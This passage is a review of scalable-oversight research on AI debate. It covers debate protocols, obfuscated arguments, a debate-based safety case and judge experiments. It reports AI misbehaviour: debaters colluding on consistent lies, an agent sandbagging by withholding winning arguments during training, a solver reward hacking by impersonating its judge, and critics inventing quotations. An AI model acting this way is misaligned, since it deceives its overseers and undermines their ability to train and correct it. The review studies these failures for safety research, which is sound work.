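| Token limit | One agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
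| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

At every limit from 500 tokens up, a single agent had the highest average. Debate always had a higher average than parallel subtasks. In 48 separate comparisons by model, question set and limit, debate beat parallel subtasks 38 times and tied three times.

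The questions were poorly suited to being split into parallel subtasks, because each step in answering them depended on the one before. The debate was also limited, because the agents saw only each other's final answers and couldn't check the reasoning behind them.

Debate's win at 100 tokens is misleading because the Gemini models don't strictly follow the limit. Under a 100-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported usage was more than 300 tokens in debates but only 84 when it worked alone. The highest limits don't equalize token use either, because an agent can stop early. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on one question set, a single Qwen agent used about 1,300 and a debate used about 4,100.

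The fairest comparison is probably at the 500-token limit with Qwen and DeepSeek, where both designs used nearly the whole budget. A single agent beat debate there by 2 to 6 points on both question sets with both models. It kept its lead with these models at every higher limit, even though the debates used more tokens.

With Gemini, by contrast, debate beat a single agent in seven of eight comparisons at the two highest token limits and tied in the eighth. More thinking may explain part of that lead. Tran and Kiela also prompted a single agent to consider several interpretations of the question before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder question set and a limit of 5,000 tokens, this raised the single agent's score from 41.9% to 45.5%, compared with 47.0% for debate. Gemini's token counts are too unreliable to show whether debate would keep the remaining lead under a truly equal budget.

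Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit includes eight studies that compared multi-agent systems with repeated sampling or a matched budget. The multi-agent systems had a lower average in all eight.

Giving the designs equal budgets doesn't isolate the effect of how they combine answers, because they also start from different answers. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) kept the starting answers the same. Two teams of agents each wrote a solution to an optimization problem, and then either the teams debated or a separate judge chose between the solutions. In 34 cases both solutions were wrong, so a judge that only chose between them could not succeed, but debate produced a correct solution in eight. Some of those eight might also have been solved without debate if each team had rechecked its own work.

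### How messages lose information

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that agents write from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I*(*Y*; *C*) is the mutual information between *Y* and *C*, the amount by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Rewriting or summarizing *C* can't add information about the answer, and it may remove some.

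An ideal agent that has *C* could write the messages itself and then decide exactly as the orchestrator would. It can therefore always match the accuracy of an orchestrator that sees only the messages, and it can do better whenever the messages leave out something useful.

Suppose there are four equally likely explanations for a strange entry in a company's accounts. The full documents identify the right one, which takes 2 bits of information. A subagent's summary rules out only two of the four, so it carries 1 bit. An ideal reader with the full documents always picks the right explanation, but with only the summary must guess between the remaining two and is right half the time.

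Tran and Kiela found signs of this kind of loss in their logs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 questions. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent lost the right answer in the same way on nine of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

The theorem compares ideal readers, but a real model may use a long context badly. It can overlook a note on page 80 or be misled by irrelevant text. The agent then effectively has a degraded version of *C*, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this contains more information than the messages. In the example, an agent that loses track of the documents and can rule out only one explanation will be right a third of the time, while an orchestrator with the summary will be right half the time. Subagents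 with short, clean contexts can therefore help even though their reports leave things out.

To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in Qwen's reasoning with random ones before it gave its answer.

| Words replaced | One agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| 70% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The team outperformed the single agent only when most of the text was damaged. When the researchers instead inserted up to 30 irrelevant sentences, the single agent still did better. The experiment supports the argument only indirectly, since the damaged text was the model's own reasoning, not a long document. It also tested only the sequential design, so it doesn't show whether debate or an orchestrator would do better.

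The inequality also assumes that the messages come entirely from material the single agent has. That assumption fails when subagents run searches that a single agent would never get to, as they could in the finance test. More generally, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, messages can add information about the answer only if the agents hold relevant evidence that they don't all share. Three subagents can do this if one has read the notes, another the filings and the third the transcripts. Debaters who have all read the same annual report have no new evidence to give each other, although the extra thinking may still help them.

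Even then, the agents have to pass on the right evidence and use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open model on a task in which each debater held different clues to a question with four possible answers. The debaters did worse than random guessing and worse than control agents whose messages contained material that didn't match the question.

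## How debate is meant to help a weaker judge

Researchers could score the designs in those comparisons because they had an answer key. A person supervising a very capable system may have no key and no way to work out the answer. This is a particular problem during training, because developers train models partly on human ratings. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training rewards convincing answers even when they are wrong.

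Irving and colleagues start from what a person can check without help. People can demonstrate some tasks and only recognize success at others, such as a simulated robot's backflip. On harder tasks, they may miss a flaw in an answer unless someone points it out. A second model could do that, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the first model needs a chance to reply. In a debate, the models continue this exchange until the judge can decide.

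### The debate game

Two models receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, and training makes both models better at winning.

Neither debater has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Developers could instruct the judge to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. A debater can win by refuting a single point, even if its opponent made several others. After training, developers can use a model's answers without running the debate. To save human time, they can also train another model to imitate the human judge and decide most of the training debates.

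The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, every false statement gives the opponent a chance to win, so the best strategy is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test for each kind of question.

### Narrowing an argument to one step

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose debater A says there are 173 primes from 1 to 1,024. There are 172, and A has wrongly included 1,001. The judge can add, and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check all 1,024.

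A has to split its total between the two halves of the range. It claims 97 primes up to 512 and 76 above, and the judge confirms that these add up to 173. Debater B says the second count is wrong. A then splits that half the same way, and B again picks the part with the error.

| Exchanges so far | Range in dispute | A's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 76 | 75 |
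| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 3 | 897 to 1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 5 | 993 to 1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 1,001 to 1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 only | 1 | 0 |

After ten exchanges, the judge only has to decide whether 1,001 is prime. It equals 7 × 11 × 13, so it isn't prime and B wins. A can't avoid losing by putting the error in a different part of the count, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts must be wrong too. If A's counts had all been right, B would have had to dispute a correct count every time and would have lost at the end. A range of about a billion numbers would take only 30 exchanges.

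The full case for an answer forms a tree of every argument and every possible reply, and a debate follows one branch. Irving and colleagues compare this to the game Go. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and the result of one game is evidence about which player is better.

### What unlimited debaters could prove

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

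- Working alone, it can solve the problems in the class called P.
- If a model shows it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP, which includes many scheduling puzzles.
- If two models debate for a polynomial number of turns and play perfectly, it can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

PSPACE includes finding the winner under perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof uses the fact that any yes-or-no question *q* in PSPACE can take the form

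∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1,

where *H* is the judge and 1 means that it accepts. The formula says that A has a first statement such that, whatever B replies, A has a next statement, and so on until the judge accepts. In other words, A has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes.

The judge doesn't have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of *s* basic operations can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits. A writes down the result of every operation, and B uses 20 bits to identify one that is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, the result of that operation and its two inputs.

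Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the primes example, B has to know which half contains the error, and no real model could count the primes in a large enough range to find out. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning, which the PSPACE result leaves out.

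### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, with human judges. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

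They found no remedy for what they call an obfuscated argument. This is a false argument with many plausible steps, a few of which are wrong, and neither debater can find the wrong ones.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime. A quick test proves this without revealing the number's factors, and ordinary computers have no known efficient way to find them. Suppose A claims that the number is prime. It picks a value *X* and says the number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. B knows that at least one of these statements is false but would have to find a factor to tell which. If B guesses, A can split that range again. So splitting the range, which exposed A's false count of primes, helps A defend a false claim here.

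Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than running the test. But they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, such as one about a ball on a string, and these were hard to distinguish from honest ones. To make such an argument, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. After many such claims, it probably has some false ones to base its argument on, and it doesn't need to know which they are.

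Suppose a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. If the judge checks 100 of them at random, it has only a 10% chance of finding the false one. If the judge refused to trust long arguments, it would reject long honest ones too. If an honest argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, and each seems 99.9% likely to be right independently of the others, the whole argument seems only 37% likely to be right.

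An honest debater can't always give a shorter argument, because experts often rely on intuitions built up from many cases, which a layperson can't check. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough for the debaters to search for flaws, and those robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. Later protocols try to use each kind.

### Doubly-efficient debate

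In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), debater A must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. Debater B can go through the steps and name one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and it can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same no matter how long the argument is.

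A second version of the protocol uses probabilities because people don't always agree. In one example, debater A reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. A has to estimate the share of human raters who would agree about the flaw, say 75%. If debater B objects, raters consider that one study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to A's estimate. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

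This version works only if small changes in the raters' opinions have a limited effect on the final answer. Even if the effect is no larger than the change itself, the number of ratings required by the published formula is constant but large, at about 20 million for the disputed step. That number comes from a worst-case proof, and a practical system would presumably use far fewer.

The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that A can write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that a person could check may be far too long to produce, even if the model's own computation is short.

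### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that explore only part of an argument. They give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover states an answer and divides its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
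4. The prover divides that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats.
5. At the last level, a human judgement shows how far off the estimate was.

The prover gains if it correctly says whether the estimate was too high or too low, and loses if it gets the direction wrong. The amount depends on how far off the estimate was. At levels before the last, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by its new estimates.

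The estimator can answer a false argument without finding the flaw. Suppose the argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one at random and claims that 90% is too low. A human judge then decides whether that subclaim is true. The prover gains 0.1 if it is, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it isn't, so on average it gains nothing. In the original kind of debate, the prover's opponent would have had to pick the false subclaim and would have succeeded only one time in ten.

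The main theorem shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. It also shows that some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without using much more computation than the prover does. The bound on that computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few subclaims.

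An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only limited doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of changing, for some small number *ρ*. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. At least a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of disappearing. But if a proof needs all of its 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the proof fails could be as high as 100%.

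The original definition of stability was faulty and led to an error in the main theorem, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.

If a true answer has no stable argument that the prover can find, the prover loses. The protocol therefore rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. Its guarantee also applies only on average. Training should push the prover towards right answers, but the rewards in a particular debate can still favour a wrong one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees, based on strategies that are best whatever the opponent does. These results all assume idealized debaters, and only experiments can show whether training real models this way makes them honest.

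### How a subagent's report differs

An orchestrator reading a subagent's report is in a position similar to the judge's, because the subagent has read the filings and the orchestrator hasn't. But the orchestrator hears only one side. If the subagent leaves out the accounting change involving the subsidiary, there is no opponent with a reason to point it out.

This resembles consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same comparison for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The analogy is limited because a consultant argues for an assigned answer, which in many experiments is wrong half the time. A subagent normally has no side to defend and is more likely to overlook something than to lie. The orchestrator may also be as capable as the subagent and could open the filings itself. Consultancy experiments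 therefore can't show how often subagents mislead orchestrators.

Amplification, another proposal for scalable oversight, is closer to orchestration than debate is. A person divides a hard question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. Training the model on the combined answers then improves it. Irving and colleagues point out that amplification can also, in theory, solve every problem in PSPACE.

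However, in the standard form of amplification, the person, or a model imitating the person, has to think of the subquestion that would expose an error. In a debate, an opponent that may know as much as the answerer has a reason to look for the error. An orchestrator has the same disadvantage as the person in amplification because it may not know enough about the company to ask about a change in accounting method. Barnes and Christiano believe that obfuscated arguments limit amplification too.

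Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, prove that a judge can check a single untrusted model without an opponent when the final answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The judge can check a sample of those judgements, and a sample on the order of 100 is enough if errors in 1% of them wouldn't change the answer. But the proof applies only to precisely specified computations, so it doesn't cover a subagent's summary of five years of filings.

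### What debate does not secure

If both debaters have overlooked the note about the subsidiary, neither can use it against the other. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of one model, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. But two copies, though equal in strength, are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

The debaters might also share an interest. The rules discourage cooperation because only one debater can win. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both for honesty, since the judge has no independent way to measure it and the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also consider that a capable debater might hack the system so that both sides always win. More generally, if two copies of a model want some outcome more than they want to win, the reward for exposing each other may not stop them from cooperating.

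Even a fair debate depends on the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right. A correct verdict may not be enough either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can still influence what else the judge believes by choosing which true arguments to present.

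### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where its developer plans to use it. Theirs is about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and returns something like a research paper. The developer would have to defend four claims:

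1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the agent is in use, because debate training continues.
4. In this setting, that share of errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids certain winning arguments during training, so that training never reinforces them. A debater might do this to keep humans from learning a good counterargument. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this behaviour but no reliable method.

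The second claim requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and prover-estimator debate is the proposed protocol. The claim also requires human judgements without large systematic errors. Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but the agent would learn to exploit a bias that most judges share.

The fourth claim limits the argument to low-stakes work, where a few bad decisions cannot do much damage. If one wrong answer could be catastrophic, a low error rate would not be enough.

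Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case on this basis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas safety cases in established safety-critical industries deal with hazards throughout a system's life. That criticism applies only partly to this sketch, which covers how developers train the agent and requires them to keep training it during use.

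## What experiments with judges have found

Experiments replace the idealized debaters and judges of the proofs with ordinary models and people. Researchers give the judge questions that are hard to answer alone and measure how often a debate leads the judge to the right answer.

### The hidden-text design

Most early experiments put the judge at a disadvantage by hiding a text. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Both debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the question and two possible answers. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other the wrong one. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it. After three rounds, the judge chose an answer.

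Researchers compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with the same judge's accuracy without help and, where possible, when given the full text. They also compare it with the judge's accuracy after consultancy, in which they usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

That assignment makes consultancy easy to beat. If the judge accepts a right adviser's answer with probability *r* and a wrong adviser's answer with probability *w*, the judge's accuracy is

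(*r* + 1 − *w*) / 2.

A judge who believes every consultant therefore scores 50%. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, an AI judge in earlier work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge would score 54% if it accepted 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. Debate can beat that score just by giving the judge a reason to doubt the consultant.

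### Results up to 2024

The first experiments found that debate didn't help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the whole text. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), each side also responded to the other's argument, and judges still did about as well without the arguments.

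In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that, with human debaters and consultants, judges were right more often in debates (84%) than in consultancies (74%). Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. With AI debaters and consultants, judges were right about equally often in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%). The AI argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges hardly needed an opponent to expose it.

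Khan and colleagues then made AI debaters more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one most likely to convince a judge.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more, from an earlier study |

In these debates, selecting for persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, so judges became more accurate. Judges became less accurate in consultancy, where selection gave more help to consultants arguing for the wrong answer. This was the first good evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though it covered only debates about stories that the debaters could quote.

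In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested how much debate's benefit depended on the debaters having a text that the judge couldn't see. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and equal or weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. On the three tasks with a hidden text, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but not the judge answering with access to the text. On most of the other tasks, which included maths, logic and science, the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

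Researchers also let the AI choose which answer to defend. When a single AI consultant argued for its choice unopposed, it convinced the judge equally often whether that choice was right or wrong. In debate, the judge accepted slightly fewer right choices but rejected many more wrong ones.

This difference matters for training because a reward that is the same for right and wrong answers doesn't encourage honesty. Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, therefore propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Suppose a judge gives either answer an 80% chance of being right after hearing a consultant defend it. The consultant then gets the same reward for lying as for honesty. If an opponent in a debate cuts the false answer's chance to 40%, honesty gets the larger reward. Judge accuracy can fail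 to capture this advantage because today's models are mostly truthful, so a judge who simply trusted them would score well.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves. AI judges answered questions about hidden texts more accurately when the debaters had this training. Training consultants to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

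### People with beliefs of their own

Judges in the real world often have an opinion before a debate starts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. The benefit was largest for people with mainstream views. When these judges were wrong beforehand and stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and 9.9% after a debate.

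In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports a test with a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and no hidden text. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably misjudge a claim about past American policy on them.

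People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group started ten points lower, perhaps by chance, so it had more room to improve. With groups this small, the final gap of nine points could also be due to chance. In two more groups, accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points after people read debates and before they discussed them with others. Debate probably helped, but by less than the 16 points in the main comparison.

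Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it.

Carro and colleagues also put true or false beliefs into the AI judges' instructions, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised accuracy by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made almost no difference for the other three large models. The paper's title therefore draws too sharp a contrast between people and AI models, since some models that start from a false belief can also learn from a debate.

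### Critics for code and puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied tasks with no hidden information and with answers that a program can check. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. It did not have to defend an answer it thought was wrong, which makes this a fairer baseline than the usual one.

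The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has 70% accuracy but scores only about 41 out of 100 on macro-F1, because it never catches a wrong solution.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
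|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers only verdicts that turned out to be right.

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also tested the critic's objection themselves, for instance by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic had written.

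Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. When the judge was given simpler instructions, the first pairing's gain shrank to 7.3 points, mainly because the judge did better in consultancy.

Most of the improvement came from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. Approving wrong solutions is the kind of error that matters most when verdicts are used as training rewards.

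### Training against a judge

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may fail once a model is optimized for its approval. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated this optimization without training a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof questions, and the researchers simulated choosing the solution that a weaker judge rated highest from up to 20. On programming questions, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. When the judge first read a critique of each solution, accuracy no longer fell.

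Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) then did the full training at Google DeepMind, as reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition maths problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each final answer was right. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In the debate condition, the model that solved the problems also acted as a critic and wrote a short objection for the judge to read.

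The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, a pattern called reward hacking. One trick was to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses used tricks like this. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the worst tricks didn't appear.

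| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between rewards from the judge alone and rewards based on correct answers. The two-point gain is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Keeping accuracy at its peak is more useful in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

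These results required limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, it produced long objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

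### Opposition, quotations or more text

Extra text doesn't explain most of the gain from debate, although a debate gives the judge more to read than a single answer does. Khan and colleagues limited debates and consultancies to the same 900 words, and debate still did better. In Elasky and colleagues' programming test, adding a second independent consultant doubled the computation but didn't close the gap with debate. Arcadia Alignment gave the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the critique and rebuttal would have used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on formal proofs.

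In the hidden-text experiments, judges needed verified quotations because a debater could otherwise invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote. The judges did best when debaters could only quote, because any argument in a debater's own words gave the wrong side more room to mislead.

The effect of opposition is harder to separate from the effect of a second opinion. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer, so it was closer to an independent reviewer than an opponent. The critic's first message produced nearly all of the gain. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairings where debate helped. Khan and colleagues' AI judges also did best after only one or two rounds.

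*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests the effect of opposition more directly by having two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of debating. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better with cooperation than with debate, while stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to follow a joint explanation than to decide between two skilled opponents. These figures cover only this pair of advisers, because results for the other pair hardly varied with the judge's ability.

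Opposition between solver and critic may matter more in training than in picking the best of several answers. Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic was about as useful as one selected to beat the solver, though its small sample could have missed a modest difference. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. Picking the best of 20 answers finds only tricks the model already sometimes produces, whereas long training can find new ones, so the critic probably has to keep learning too.

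Letting the judge compare answers did not prevent reward hacking either. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions side by side and rewarded the one it preferred, reward hacking began sooner than when the judge saw only one.

### When the wrong debater wins

A debater arguing for the wrong answer can win because its opponent argues badly, a problem that a better opponent could fix. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong, and the most common cause was a weak case for the right answer, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

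Flaws in the judge are more worrying because training can teach debaters to exploit them. Khan and colleagues' AI judges preferred longer arguments even when those arguments were worse, sometimes trusted quotations marked as unverified, and could change their verdict when the order of the two answers was switched. Human judges were less sensitive to the order.

In the 2026 training experiment, debaters learned to use such flaws. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and wrote in capital letters. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy close to its level with the normal judge, although the solver's replies also became aggressive.

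Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the critics learned to object anyway because they were rewarded for winning. In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for leading a weaker judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. This suggests that convincing the judge takes a different skill from recognizing the right answer.

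Persuasiveness can also depend on what a model believes rather than on what is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect on questions without a correct answer. If two copies of a model share a false belief, the copy assigned to defend the truth may therefore be at a disadvantage.

People don't reliably notice when an AI is defending a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested conversations with a single AI and found that true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. People gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so about 12% of all first answers were both confident and right. True claims also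 had a smaller advantage over false ones when the persuader was an AI than when it was a person.

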